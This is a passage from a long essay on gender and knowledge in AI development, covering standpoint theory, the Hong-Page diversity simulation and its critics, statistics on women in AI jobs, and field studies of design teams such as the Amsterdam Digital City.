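Adam's criticism of Soar shows that its developers had no grounds for assuming that women solve such problems in the same way, though it does not show that women solve them differently. Testing a wider range of people could have settled the question, so Soar mainly lacked data. Cyc's fault was one of judgement, because somebody had to decide which statements were uncontroversial, and the people who decided found those statements obvious themselves.

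Legal expert systems of the time usually predicted whether a case would succeed. Adam proposed one that would show an injured person similar past cases and let that person decide, because she thought the legal system's misogyny had undercut women's trust in their own judgement. Keyes and Creel point out that this design treats the user as a knower whose judgement helps to evaluate her case. Adam also proposed a language program modelled on how women repair conversations that go wrong. She acknowledged that her model described white, middle-class, Anglo-American speech.

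Developers no longer enter most of an AI system's knowledge by hand. Keyes and Creel argue that there is still a question of whose knowledge a system holds, because the photographs, encyclopedia articles and web pages that developers now use also come from a limited range of people. They doubt that adding the missing people always solves the problem. When critics showed that facial recognition was biased, companies used the criticism to justify bringing more diverse populations into their surveillance systems.

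### Two kinds of expertise in one team

In 2017, a Twitter user posted a video of an automatic soap dispenser. It gave soap to a white man but did not respond to a Black man's hand until he put a white paper towel under the sensor. The user wrote in the caption that the video showed why diversity in technology mattered. Many people who replied disagreed, and some pointed out that anyone who tested the machine on several skin tones would have found the fault.

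That reply is correct, but it doesn't explain why nobody ran the test. Stinson and Vlaad's explanation is that computer scientists commonly try their programs on themselves first. The three most cited papers on face recognition all use the authors' own faces as test images. If a team's members look alike, so will its first test cases. Stinson and Vlaad add that this explanation covers only a small part of AI, since most systems don't analyze people's bodies, and that a small company cannot employ someone from every group.

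They also complain that people rarely say what they mean by diversity. They take three meanings from Steel and colleagues' *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* (2018):

- *Egalitarian* diversity is greatest when a team has equal numbers from each group.
- *Normic* diversity grows as more of the team differs from a supposed norm, such as white men.
- *Representational* diversity depends on how closely the team matches a reference population.

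A complaint that a team has too few women could mean that women make up less than 50 percent of it, or less than 100 percent. If the comparison is with the general public, it could mean less than 52 percent, and if it is with computer science graduates in the year when women's share peaked, less than 37 percent. Stinson and Vlaad favour egalitarian or normic diversity, at least as a start. A team that aims to match the population may keep adding people from large groups whose outlook it already has.

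Their main idea is to distinguish two kinds of expertise. *Technical expertise* is specialised knowledge from study or practice, such as the ability to build a model. *Standpoint expertise* typically comes from living in a particular social position. Following the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, they divide each kind into two levels. People with *contributory* expertise can do the work of a field. People with *interactional* expertise can follow and join its discussions but can't do the work, like someone who can read mathematical proofs but can't write them.

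Stinson and Vlaad then imagine a network of four people:

| Person | Standpoint expertise | Technical expertise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contributory | None |
| 2 | None | Contributory |
| 3 | Contributory | Interactional |
| 4 | Some tacit knowledge | Contributory |

Persons 1 and 2 have little to say to each other. In the chatbot project, Person 1 might be Ruth, and Person 2 an engineer who treats her remark about the word "pain" as a matter of wording. Person 3, a patient who has learned how developers label data, can explain that the chatbot's first question sorts women like her into the wrong group. Person 4, an engineer who has spent time with such patients, can see how to change the question and the labels. Stinson and Vlaad call the result *emergent expertise*, because the group now knows something that none of its members knew alone. Such knowledge may not emerge even when the right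 people are present, and colleagues in AI may ignore standpoint expertise unless the person who has it also has technical knowledge.

Their historical example is AIDS research in the late 1980s. Doctors wanted drug trials with rigid standards and tightly controlled variables. Activists, many of them gay men whose friends were dying, wanted trials that would get usable treatments to patients quickly. They learned the medical vocabulary, attended specialist conferences and joined existing debates among researchers. They and the doctors developed a more "pragmatic" kind of trial.

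This case supports the idea that people need some of each other's expertise before they can work together. It is less clear how much the activists achieved through their knowledge and how much through political pressure, since protests and a sympathetic gay press also supported them. They changed the research without first being hired to work on it, which suggests that hiring is not the only way to bring standpoint expertise into a project.

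Airport body scanners are a harder case than the soap dispenser. Before a traveller steps in, an officer presses a pink or a blue button, and the machine compares the traveller's body with a female or a male model. Sasha Costanza-Chock (2020) describes how trans travellers can set off the alarm whichever button the officer presses. Better calibration cannot fix this, because both models are built on a norm about what bodies are like. Trans people identified the pattern by comparing experiences, but they also had to learn from security staff how the buttons worked. A developer might have learned all this through research, as Stinson and Vlaad allow, but would first have had to realise that there was something to ask about.

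### What the Hong and Page result shows

Stinson and Vlaad also cite a simulation in which randomly chosen teams beat teams of the best individuals. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, placed 2,000 points on a circle, each representing a possible solution, and gave each a random value between 0 and 100, with higher values meaning better solutions.

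Each "problem solver" in the model is a list of three different numbers from 1 to 12, which gives 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers. The solver (1, 4, 11) checks the point one step clockwise, then four steps on, then eleven steps on. It moves whenever it finds a higher value and stops when none of its three checks finds one. Solvers in a team take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until none of them can find a higher value. The team's score is the average value of its stopping points over all possible starting points.

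Averaged over 50 trials, teams of the ten best individual solvers scored 92.56 and teams of ten random solvers scored 94.53. When the lists could use numbers up to 20, the scores were 93.52 and 96.08. The best solvers tended to have similar lists, so they got stuck in the same places. The random teams also gave up little ability for their variety, since in one typical run the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3.

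Hong and Page added a theorem, which rests on these assumptions:

1. Solvers never make a solution worse.
2. No solver always finds the best solution.
3. Wherever one solver gets stuck short of the best solution, some other solver can improve on it.
4. One solver is better than all the rest.

With probability one, there are then team and pool sizes at which a randomly drawn team beats a team of the best performers from the pool. In the proof, the random team is large enough to include every type of solver, so it cannot get stuck. The pool is so large that the team of top performers consists only of copies of the best solver, which all get stuck in the same places.

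The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, objected that the Hong-Page theorem has nothing to do with hiring. She illustrates its proof with a die that picks one of six solvers on each roll. Fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six solvers, and the best fifty out of 10,000 rolls will almost certainly be fifty copies of the best solver. An employer cannot hire fifty copies of one applicant, and fifty people would not duplicate each other's work exactly. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) gives counterexamples that arise without some of the theorem's technical assumptions, and it proves a rival theorem, under revised assumptions, in which ability trumps diversity.

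These criticisms of the theorem do not refute the simulation. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated it with teams of nine, and the random team won in 97.6 percent of 1,000 runs. Thompson had also reproduced the result but attributed it to randomness, because the most diverse teams she could build did worse than a typical random team. In *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, an earlier version of their paper, Grim and colleagues found that their most diverse teams did better. The findings probably differ because the two sides measured diversity differently. Hong and Page's measure, which Thompson used, counts (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different because no number is in the same place. Grim and colleagues instead built teams that repeated as few numbers as possible, so the benefit seems to come from the range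 of steps a team can try.

Grim and colleagues' more serious objection is that a high score in the model is poor evidence of ability. The values on the circle are random, so a solver's score on one circle barely predicts its score on the next. The correlation was only 0.16 in the earlier version of the paper. Real experts can handle new problems of the same type. To model this, Grim and colleagues smoothed the circle by placing random values at scattered points and joining them with slopes. A little smoothing raised the correlation to 0.89. Once the random values were more than about four steps apart on average, teams of the best solvers beat randomly chosen teams, though by small margins.

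Random teams regained their lead when the lists could draw on a larger set of numbers. Mixed teams with three or four experts out of nine did best when all members searched at once instead of in turn. A separate replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when. Research on human groups also suggests that the answer depends on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that diversity matters more than individual ability when people estimate a quantity, while ability tends to matter more in hard technical problems.

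The model also does not represent gender. Hong and Page say that they deal only with *functional* diversity, meaning differences in how people represent problems and try to solve them. They think it plausible that gender, race and age influence these differences, but they warn that groups of mixed identity often have more conflict and less trust. Someone who cites their result as a reason to hire women also has to argue that women would approach the particular problem in ways the team now lacks, and that the team would use what they found. Grim and colleagues, whose own result concerns smoother circles, say it does not show that gender diversity will hinder scientific discoveries, and that Hong and Page's result likewise does not show that it will bring more of them.

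Research on real groups gives a better reason to expect a benefit. Fazelpour and Fleisher review evidence that people in socially uniform groups overestimate how much knowledge they have in common, so they fail to share information and tend to keep their doubts to themselves. People in mixed groups expect disagreement and prepare for it. This effect can occur even if women don't think differently from men, as long as the members expect to differ. Fazelpour and Fleisher add that mixed groups can have more friction, that the benefit depends on an egalitarian culture, and that differences in background may matter little in routine work.

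### Is there a women's standpoint?

Saying that a team needs women's perspective may sound like a claim that women think alike or know certain things by nature, which critics call *essentialism*. Feminists have particular reason to avoid this view, since employers have long used supposed facts about women's nature to keep them out of jobs.

Standpoint theorists respond that a standpoint has to be achieved. The philosopher Alison Wylie denies that being a woman automatically gives anyone insight, and Fazelpour and Fleisher hold that people outside a group can reach its standpoint if they join its members in inquiry. Stinson and Vlaad interpret an experiment with programmers in the same way, because it found no evidence that women wrote less biased algorithms than men.

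If a standpoint comes from reflecting on one's situation, the case for simply hiring more women is weaker, and a company that wants that standpoint should look for people who have done the reflecting. Safiya Noble, who studies bias in search engines, has suggested that technology companies hire graduates in gender studies and Black studies. A woman engineer who has never given gender much thought may have no standpoint to offer, while a man who has spent years working with a women's health group may have one. The remaining reason to prefer women is that they are more likely to have the standpoint, because people who live in a situation have more occasion to think about it.

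Some firms might prefer to train the engineers they already have. *Feminist epistemology for machine learning systems design* (Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude, 2023) describes workshops in which participants used ideas such as Haraway's situated knowledge to examine their own standpoints and the communities to which they felt accountable. The participants designed speculative systems, so the workshops do not show whether such training improves real ones.

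In the 1990s, the philosopher Cassandra Pinnick raised the more basic objection that Harding offered no empirical evidence that research from marginalised standpoints is better. Supporters can answer with cases such as the AIDS trials. But they choose these cases because the standpoint made a difference, so the cases are evidence that it can help, but not of how often it does.

### Differences among women

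Even a standpoint that women have worked to achieve may not be shared by all women. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw argued that racism and sexism combine to produce distinct forms of oppression, so a Black woman's experience is not just the racism Black men face added to the sexism white women face. Stinson and Vlaad apply this argument to diversity programmes, which they say often end up helping white, middle-class women. Adam recognised that her language program would have had a similar bias.

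One can reply that a project needs only the standpoints that bear on it. The makers of a heart-attack chatbot need to hear from women with unusual symptoms, and perhaps from women who describe pain in a second language, but not from every kind of woman. However, nobody may know in advance which differences matter. Stinson and Vlaad cite a dispute about the murders of trans women in the United States. Many people attribute these murders to a combination of sexism and hostility to trans people, but some have argued that the oppression of sex workers is the more important factor. A researcher who consulted only trans women who had never done sex work could miss that factor.

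Stinson and Vlaad treat including every standpoint as an ideal to work towards, though it may be impossible to reach. Longino's conditions suggest a more practical step, which is to give outsiders a recognised way to criticise a system and require its developers to respond. A team can then learn about differences it failed to anticipate.

### Who gets into the room

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò accepts standpoint theory but thinks people apply it badly. In a 2020 talk abstract for CEPPA, a philosophy centre at St Andrews, he calls its basic claims "entirely unobjectionable" and blames the trouble on habits of deference. *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* begins with Helen, a freelance journalist who had dropped a story because she did not know what it was like to be Black, and who offered Táíwò her notes instead. Táíwò is Black, but he is also a professor, and on many subjects he may be no closer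 than Helen to the people a story is about.

The abstract for Táíwò's Holy Cross talk, *Being in the Room Privilege* (2022), notes that the people most affected by injustice are disproportionately likely to be in prison, short of work, or among the 44 percent of the world's population without internet access. They are seldom in the rooms where powerful people talk, so deference there benefits the better-off members of their groups. The introduction to his Jacobin interview, *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022), adds that deference caricatures marginalised people and weakens relationships between people working for the same ends.

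A woman who works as an engineer at an AI company has, almost by definition, got past many of the obstacles that keep other women out. She learned computing at school or elsewhere, and she found a way to combine the job with any caring responsibilities. If her colleagues take her view as the view of women in general, they are generalizing from one woman whose experience is unusual. If they accept whatever she says about women, they also fail to treat her as an epistemic peer, because they would test a peer's reasons.

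A woman on the team may still know things that the men do not, since she has been a woman patient and a woman job applicant, so Táíwò's argument is no reason to leave her out. He wants people to build institutions that bring in knowledge from those who are not already included. One of his examples is Flint, Michigan, where residents who knew something was wrong with their water worked with scientists who could test it. For a symptom chatbot, the equivalent would be to give women who cannot easily see a doctor a say in its questions and tests, since they are likely to depend on it most.

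## Counts of women in AI work

People who argue that AI development wrongs women as knowers assume that women hold a minority of the positions in which people decide what a system is for and whether it works. Every recent count supports this assumption. The counts differ on how small the minority is and whether it is growing, mostly because they cover different groups of people.

### New hires and executives

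LinkedIn published the newest figures in August 2026, using the job histories on its members' profiles. According to its press release, *New LinkedIn Research Finds Women Account for Just 26% of AI Hires* (WebWire), women made up 26 percent of people hired into AI jobs in the United States in 2025, compared with 50 percent of people hired into other jobs.

AI jobs vary widely in how much decision-making they involve. Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) reports that about equal numbers of women and men work as data annotators, who label training material for a median listed pay of $51,000. Men were 82 percent of those hired as "member of technical staff", a title common in AI laboratories for people who combine research with engineering, where the median was $223,000. Women were 20 percent of those hired as head of AI and 26 percent of those hired as director of AI. The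 overall figure of 26 percent seems to include annotators, and if so, it overstates women's share of the jobs that involve judgement.

These figures are shares of one year's hires, but some journalists have treated them as shares of everyone in the job. Burleigh (2026), for example, writes in *Women only accounted for 26% of hires in jobs with AI skills* that women make up only 20 percent of heads of AI. LinkedIn has also tracked women's share of member of technical staff roles over several years. WomenTech Network's *Women in AI Statistics 2026* (2026), a compilation of other bodies' figures, puts that share at 23 percent in 2021 and 19 percent in May 2026.

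LinkedIn studied leadership at about 15,000 companies in 27 countries (24 according to its note on methods). It classed a company as an AI company if at least a tenth of the staff had held an AI job or listed at least two AI engineering skills. Women held 13 percent of top executive AI roles at these companies, compared with about 19 percent of top executive roles outside the AI sector (Carrier Management, 2026), so most of the shortage of women at the top isn't peculiar to AI. Among directors and above, women were 31 percent of AI leaders and 39 percent of all leaders, according to the journalist Josie Cox.

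LinkedIn's analysts also estimated three "penalties" after accounting for country, type of role and other factors. Women's share was about 15 percentage points lower in top executive jobs than in junior ones, 10 points lower in AI jobs than in others, and 5 points lower at AI companies than elsewhere. These figures can't be added together to give a headcount.

Hinchliffe (2025), in *More than 40% of AI startups in California have zero women*, reports that more than two in five private AI companies in California had no women on their boards of directors. Boards choose a company's chief executive and can reject its plans.

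### Is the gap closing?

The largest independent count comes from interface, a European think tank. In *AI's Missing Link*, Pal, Lazzaroni and Mendoza (2024) searched 659 million career profiles from the data company Revelio Labs and found nearly 1.6 million people with an AI job title or one of eleven AI skills. Women made up 22 percent of this group, including 29 percent of entry-level workers and under 15 percent of senior executives.

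Two other series rely on LinkedIn. *2023 LinkedIn data on OECD.AI*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, shows slow growth in women's share of people with AI engineering skills. World Economic Forum's *Can AI fix the gender gap in STEM?* (2025) shows faster growth, with the gap narrowing in 74 of 75 countries. (STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.)

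| Women's share | People counted | Place and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | New hires into AI jobs | United States, 2025 | LinkedIn, in WebWire |
| 13% | Top AI executives at AI companies | 27 countries, published 2026 | LinkedIn, in WebWire |
| 22% | People with an AI job title or AI skill | Worldwide, 2024 | Pal and colleagues |
| 24.9%, then 26.8% | LinkedIn members with AI engineering skills | Worldwide, 2016 and 2023 | *2023 LinkedIn data on OECD.AI* |
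| 23.5%, then 29.4% | LinkedIn members listing AI engineering skills | Worldwide, 2018 and 2025 | World Economic Forum |
| 34.3% | AI professionals on LinkedIn | United States, 2025 | Stanford AI Index, in WomenTech Network |
| 35% | AI workforce estimated from skills and occupations | Some OECD countries, 2018–2020 | OECD, in WomenTech Network |

Combining rows from a table like this can produce misleading trends. The compilation also quotes a World Economic Forum and LinkedIn figure of 30 percent for 2022. Comparing that with the OECD site's 26.8 percent for 2023 suggests that women's share fell by about three points in a year, but the OECD site's own series rose over that year in 33 of 43 countries. The 22 percent in the interface study matches a World Economic Forum figure from 2018, but the two studies defined AI workers differently, so the match doesn't establish that there were six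 years without progress.

The definition of AI talent has changed even within LinkedIn's data. The 2023 figures counted members who worked in an AI occupation, such as machine learning engineer or data scientist, according to *LinkedIn data*, a note on methods. *The AI Workforce*, a later article on the OECD site, describes a wider rule that also counts anyone who lists two AI engineering skills. The OECD site advises caution in comparing versions of the data.

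A count by job title misses people with general titles such as "Lead Scientist" and "Principal Engineer", so Pal and colleagues also searched for skills, and found 63 percent of their sample through skills alone. But a person who lists "machine learning" may use it every day or have taken one course, and Revelio's software had guessed about half of the matching skills from other information in the profile. When the researchers looked up 100 people from their sample, they could not confirm 16 as AI talent, partly because some profiles had changed or disappeared.

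The World Economic Forum's *How AI is worsening workplace gender gaps* (2025) cites LinkedIn research in which women were more likely than men to leave AI skills off their profiles. A count based on listed skills therefore probably understates women's share. If women began listing their skills more often, the gap would appear to narrow even without any of them changing jobs.

Most of these counts rely on guesses about gender. LinkedIn uses a member's own statement where there is one, and otherwise pronouns or a first name. Revelio uses first names, and the interface study counted a person as a woman if more than half the people with that name are women. Misjudging women and men at the same rate makes the gap look smaller than it is, because there are more men to mistake for women than women to mistake for men. If women are 22 percent of a field and the software misjudges 5 percent of each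 sex, its count of women will include 20.9 percent of the field who are women and 3.9 percent who are men, for a total of 24.8 percent.

Counts based on online profiles also depend on who keeps one. The number of Revelio profiles equals 94 percent of the labour force in the United States, 25 percent in Germany and under 4 percent in China, so a "worldwide" share is weak evidence about Chinese AI workers. Sex also affects who joins. *The AI Workforce* reports that in 2024 the proportion of men on LinkedIn with AI engineering skills was 74 percent higher than the proportion of women. If LinkedIn had equal numbers of men and women, women would be about 36 percent of members with those skills. The Stanford AI Index put women at 30.5 percent of AI professionals on LinkedIn that year, and the two figures are consistent only if women are roughly 43 percent of members.

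Trends are most reliable when they use one definition throughout. Measured this way, women's share of people with AI skills has probably risen by a few percentage points in about a decade, while their share of a leading technical job in AI laboratories has fallen since 2021. These trends are compatible because AI skills have spread into schools, hospitals and banks, and the laboratories employ only a small part of the people who have them.

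### Who appears in the news as an expert

News coverage also shapes readers' ideas of who understands AI. A 2023 *New York Times* guide to the people behind the AI movement named no women, according to Brookings, an American research institute.

*Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026), from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, a media research centre, draws on more than 78,000 American news articles about AI, a survey of US adults and records of people's web browsing. Headlines named men 14.6 times as often as women, and articles cited men as experts 4.3 times as often, so women made up about 6 percent of the people named in headlines and 19 percent of the experts cited.

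The second figure is close to women's share of new members of technical staff (18 percent) but well below their share of American AI professionals (34 percent). Whether reporters overlook women experts therefore depends on which group they should be choosing from. The figure for headlines differs more from both shares, perhaps because so many headlines concern a few chief executives.

Both men and women surveyed said that men's needs and perspectives were better represented than women's in AI development and in AI output. This is evidence of public opinion. Most respondents have never seen a design meeting, and news coverage may have shaped their answers.

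According to IBTimes UK's *Men More Likely to Bluff About AI Knowledge* (2026), the survey of 5,403 adults also found that 53 percent of men said they recognised two senior AI figures whom the researchers had invented. Women were less likely to say this, and the sexes differed much less in factual knowledge than in confidence. Craig's good informant has to be recognisable as one, and listeners who take confidence as the sign will overrate men who bluff. The survey covered the general public, so it is only weak evidence about engineers.

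### Why there are fewer women

The epistemic argument also assumes that unjust causes account for much of the shortfall. In *Are women missing out on tech jobs?*, the public opinion analyst Karlyn Bowman (2026) accepts that discrimination exists but gives more weight to education and preference.

Degree figures suggest that much of the gender gap among people starting out in AI exists before they apply to AI companies. Women earn 21 percent of American computer science degrees, and in 2024 they earned 51 of the 295 American doctorates in AI research (17.3 percent). Their shares of AI hires (26 percent) and new members of technical staff (18 percent) are close to those figures. The comparison is rough because AI employers also recruit people with other degrees.

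Part of the gender gap appears between the degree and the job. The World Economic Forum reports that women made up 38.5 percent of STEM graduates in 2021 and 31.6 percent of people who started STEM jobs in 2022. If those new workers were all 2021 graduates, women in that class were about a quarter less likely than men to take a STEM job. Lack of training can't explain that difference, since all the graduates had STEM degrees.

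As evidence of differing career preferences, Bowman cites a survey in which 27 percent of young women and 62 percent of young men would consider a career in technology. If there were equal numbers of young women and men and all of them acted on their answers, women would be 30 percent of the people entering technology, about the same share as in the counts. Taken at face value, these answers could explain nearly the whole gap without unfair treatment by employers.

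But many young women in the same material also said that nobody had ever mentioned a technology career to them, so their answers partly reflect what adults had told them. Women's preferences have also changed a good deal, since their share of computer science degrees once reached 37 percent and is now 21 percent.

Comparisons between countries give limited support to either preference or discrimination as the explanation for women's share of AI jobs. Pal and colleagues found that women were 22.4 percent of AI workers in Sweden and 20.3 percent in Germany, two of the European countries that have done most to close the overall gender gap. Defenders of the preference view can argue that women who are free to choose often choose other work. Yet women's share was over 40 percent in Finland, which ranks second in the world on the same index of equality. It was also over 40 percent in Latvia, and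 Pal and colleagues attribute the pattern in Eastern Europe to Soviet governments encouraging women to do science. A policy that shapes women's choices for decades doesn't fit neatly under either explanation.

Evidence about hiring is much thinner. LinkedIn concludes in a press release that women "aren't being afforded these opportunities", but it gives only the share of women among people hired. Without the share among applicants, nobody can tell whether employers turned women down or women didn't apply. The 5-point penalty at AI companies is also ambiguous, since women may be less welcome there or may prefer to work elsewhere. Burleigh notes that women tend to be warier of AI than men, but argues that this doesn't fully explain the gap, because even among people who already work in AI, women are scarcer in the best-paid jobs. Sending employers matched applications under men's and women's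 names would be a better test of hiring than any of these counts.

Training also doesn't easily explain why women hold 29 percent of entry-level AI jobs at AI companies but 13 percent of top executive ones. Bowman agrees that women leave technology jobs more often than men, and mentions complaints about a "bro culture" and about having to work harder to prove themselves. She also reports that 68 percent of women in the sector prefer remote or hybrid work, against 55 percent of men, and suggests that people who are out of the office can miss promotions. Pal and colleagues list harassment, biased promotion and caring responsibilities among the causes, citing earlier research, but their own data cover only one point in time. The same gap could appear if women left, if employers passed them over, or if fewer women had joined the profession twenty years ago. Following the same people through their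 careers would separate these causes.

In the Shorenstein survey, employed women were less likely than employed men to report having AI training, mentorship or encouragement to use AI at work, which employers can provide. Both men and women who had this support used AI more and felt more confident with it. This is a correlation, and employers may offer more support to people who already show interest, but it is a reason not to treat women's lower use of AI simply as a matter of preference.

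Training and preference can explain most of the gap at entry, but they explain the gap at the top less well. This doesn't settle whether the causes are unjust. A girl whom nobody told about computing may have suffered formative epistemic injustice, but she would appear in all these figures as someone who made a choice.

### A seat is not a say

Even a perfect count would be a poor measure of who contributes knowledge. A member of technical staff may spend a year making training run faster and have no part in choosing what the model predicts. A woman in that job counts the same as a woman who can stop a release.

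The counts also leave out people who make decisions about AI products. A lawyer who refuses to approve a product or a doctor who defines its categories will rarely have an AI job title or list AI engineering skills. According to the article with the OECD site's 2023 figures, policymakers and researchers who work extensively on AI may also fall outside LinkedIn's definition. The published shares therefore don't show whether women are better or worse represented in those jobs.

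The figures also don't show which women hold the jobs. According to LinkedIn, 91 percent of American AI workers have at least a bachelor's degree, and the share is above 95 percent among heads and directors of AI and members of technical staff. That fits Táíwò's warning that the members of a group who are present when decisions are made are mostly its better-off ones.

To find out whose reasons carry weight in a project, researchers have to be present when people make the decisions, or interview them afterwards.

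## Field studies of design and data work

A few anthropologists and sociologists have watched developers at work, and others have interviewed them afterwards. Diana Forsythe, whose colleagues collected her essays in *Studying Those Who Study Us* (2001), was one of the earliest to do so in AI. She spent about a decade as an anthropologist among software designers and studied several academic laboratories that built *expert systems*, programs that apply hand-written rules to a specialised problem, such as diagnosing an infection. "Knowledge engineers", usually graduate students, interviewed an expert and turned the answers into if-then rules.

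### What expert-system builders counted as knowledge

*Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, Roy's student essay for an MIT course on the history of computing, describes how Forsythe contrasted the engineers' view of knowledge with that of social scientists. The engineers thought it was obvious what knowledge is. They believed that an expert has it and a novice lacks it, that the expert keeps it in his or her head as something like formal rules, and that it is true everywhere. Social scientists expect much of what people know to depend on where and with whom they work, and to include habits they could not put into words, so they watch people as well as interview them. The engineers relied on interviews, often with a single expert whose answers they treated as representing the whole field.

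Suppose engineers built a system to advise on drug doses by interviewing a senior physician. He would give them the rule that links dose to body weight, but he might not mention that the weights on the ward's charts are often guesses, because the nurses allow for this and he has never had to. The system would need this information, but nobody would ask the nurses, most of whom are women.

Forsythe found that the engineers described their own jobs in a similarly narrow way. They counted solving problems and writing code as work, and tended to leave out the meetings, messages and machine upkeep that filled much of the day. She connected this habit with how they interviewed experts, which also missed the social side of the work, and with a well-known fault of expert systems, which could go from good advice to nonsense when a case fell slightly outside their rules. Builders called this failure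 falling off the "knowledge cliff" and saw it as purely technical.

Forsythe's own skill was easy to overlook as well. Watching and talking to people looks like common sense, so computer scientists began doing it without training. She thought their results were superficial and unreliable. Another essay in the book, "Disappearing Women in the Social World of Computing", is about the invisibility of women themselves.

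A project on migraine, which is far more common in women than in men, shows how hard it was to build patients' knowledge into software. The team, which included Forsythe, observed consultations and interviewed patients and doctors, then built a program that took a patient's history before a visit and explained the condition and its treatment in everyday language. In "New Bottles, Old Wine", Forsythe argued that the program still carried doctors' assumptions about what patients need to know. Patients had been informants, but their answers did not displace the medical view the team started with.

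Roy objects that the engineers had a narrow idea of knowledge because their tools accepted only rules. He points out that other AI researchers of the time openly discussed what any way of representing knowledge leaves out. If he is right, hiring women as knowledge engineers would have changed little, since they would also have had to write rules and leave out the same things. Forsythe did not compare laboratories with more women to those with fewer, so her fieldwork cannot settle this. It is better evidence of how an assumption can enter a system without anyone choosing it.

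### Designing for oneself in a digital city

The main observational test of whether women's presence changes a design comes from the Netherlands and concerns an early online service rather than an AI system. De Digitale Stad, the Digital City of Amsterdam, opened in January 1994 as a ten-week experiment around local elections. It offered free e-mail and internet access through a text menu laid out like a town, with a post office for mail, a town hall for local politics and a central station for the wider internet.

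The founders wanted everyone to use it. Their proposal promised that even people who knew nothing about computers could take part, and they put public terminals around Amsterdam, including one in an old people's home. More than 3,500 people joined within a week. In a survey that April, only 9 percent of the users were women.

Rommes, Van Oost and Oudshoorn (1999), in *Gender in the Design of the Digital City of Amsterdam*, tried to explain this figure by interviewing people who had built and run the service and by reading their documents. A woman, Marleen Stikker, who had worked in new media, art and politics, founded and led the project. The planning group had four women and about fifteen men, so women made up about 21 percent of the planners, more than twice their share of the users. Stikker was also one of the three people who decided which of the group's ideas the programmers could carry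 out.

Rommes and colleagues concluded that having both women and men on the design team did not bring more attention to women as users. The designers relied on the *I-methodology*, meaning they assumed that the typical user shared their own skills and tastes.

It affected many small decisions. The team started from FreePort, a simple menu program made for American community networks, then added about six other software packages so that users would have everything the internet offered. As a result, the same key could do different things in different parts of the city. Félipe Rodriguez, the main programmer, had learned the internet by exploring it and thought users should have the fun of discovering things too. Joost Flint based the manual on how he had learned the system himself. He assured readers that the basics were easy for anyone who had worked with a computer before, a much smaller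 group than the "everyone" of the proposal and one with more men than women.

The division of work partly explains why Stikker and the other women did not prevent this. Male hackers did most of the programming, while most of the women had creative, supporting or policy jobs. Stikker helped with the programming but could not have built the system alone. A woman who moderated the online discussions told the researchers that she quickly changed her style to fit existing internet conventions.

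Stikker's aims explain another part. She had disliked earlier networks because she met mostly male science students there, who were not discussing the issues that interested her. She wanted to attract people who, like her, were interested in politics and the arts. This was also a kind of designing for oneself, and it widened the service's audience by interest rather than by sex. She had no particular interest in women's issues and did not set out to recruit women. In standpoint theorists' terms, she was a woman in charge who had not developed a standpoint on women and computers and did not wish to.

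A less mixed team redesigned the digital city later in 1994, which allows a rough comparison. According to Rommes, in *Gendered User-Representations*, six men and one woman designed the new version. Residents had demanded a say, but the designers were too busy to carry out their ideas, so users who wanted changes had to do the programming themselves. Four users joined on those terms, all male hackers.

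The new version was graphical and needed a colour monitor and a fast modem, while women users generally had older machines and slower connections. The designers kept a text version for these machines but changed it, so people had to relearn it, and they described using it as annoying. Women had also contacted other users more often than men had, and doing so now meant leaving the interface and opening another program. Many users complained, but the designers did not change it.

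The service therefore got worse for women after the team became more male, which might suggest that women's presence had helped the first time. But other things had changed too. Two government departments that helped fund the project wanted experiments from it, and its managers, who had declared it a success because so many people had joined, stopped treating ease of use as a goal. A mixed team with the same instructions might have produced the same redesign. The survey had also found women more positive than men about how easy the original version was to use, but the only women it covered were the few who had joined.

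*Configuring the User as Everybody* (Oudshoorn, Rommes and Stienstra, 2004), the fuller study that followed, compares the Digital City with New Topia, a commercial service that people used through a television and a telephone line. According to AcaWiki's summary of the article, men did most of the design there too, and the company tested the product little before launch. Its users were mainly young single men who did not own computers. The company wanted to sell to everybody but missed most of its audience, much as the Digital City's volunteers had done despite their democratic ideals. Wanting to reach everyone, whether out of idealism or for profit, is therefore poor protection against designing for oneself.

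The figure of 9 percent means little without a baseline. Most Dutch computer owners in 1994 were men, so any online service might have attracted few women. Even the public terminals, which required no computer at home, drew mostly men of about twenty, according to the designers. The interviews took place four years later and were with people who had made the service, not with women who had stayed away from it.

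Rommes and colleagues also describe designers of both sexes as "masculine" because of their attitude to technology. This loose use of the word makes the theory impossible to test, because women who design like the men are counted as masculine, so no result could show that masculine design suits women.

The narrower finding is better supported. A woman led the project and other women helped plan it, but nobody worked out what a woman new to computers would need. One case is enough to refute the idea that women's presence always changes a design, but it can't show how often their presence helps.

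### The users whom developers imagine now

Developers still tend to imagine their users as men. In *Characterizing the Default Persona During Design*, Sim, Radka and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 Americans who had worked as software developers, software engineers or technology product managers. Each imagined a user of one of four products: a health-tracking watch, a home security system, a social media platform, or glasses that overlay digital images on the world. They gave the user a first name and answered eight questions about the person, such as what an average day was like. They did not know that the researchers were interested in which pronouns they used.

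Of the developers who imagined a user of the watch, 76 percent described a man. Demand does not explain this, since men and women in a separate survey were equally interested in the watch. Members of the general public described a man 69 percent of the time, so experience in technology does not seem to correct the habit. Participants also described 21 of the 138 imagined men as tech-savvy or something similar, compared with 1 of the 44 women.

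Only 17.5 percent of the men imagined a woman as the user, compared with half of the women. If team members imagined users independently, a team with equal numbers of men and women would picture a woman about 34 percent of the time, nearly double the rate for an all-male team but well below women's share of the population. This estimate is shaky because the sample included only 34 women, and nobody in the study built anything. A company may correct its first impression by studying its customers later, but the makers of the Digital City had a survey of their users and still designed for themselves.

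### Data work

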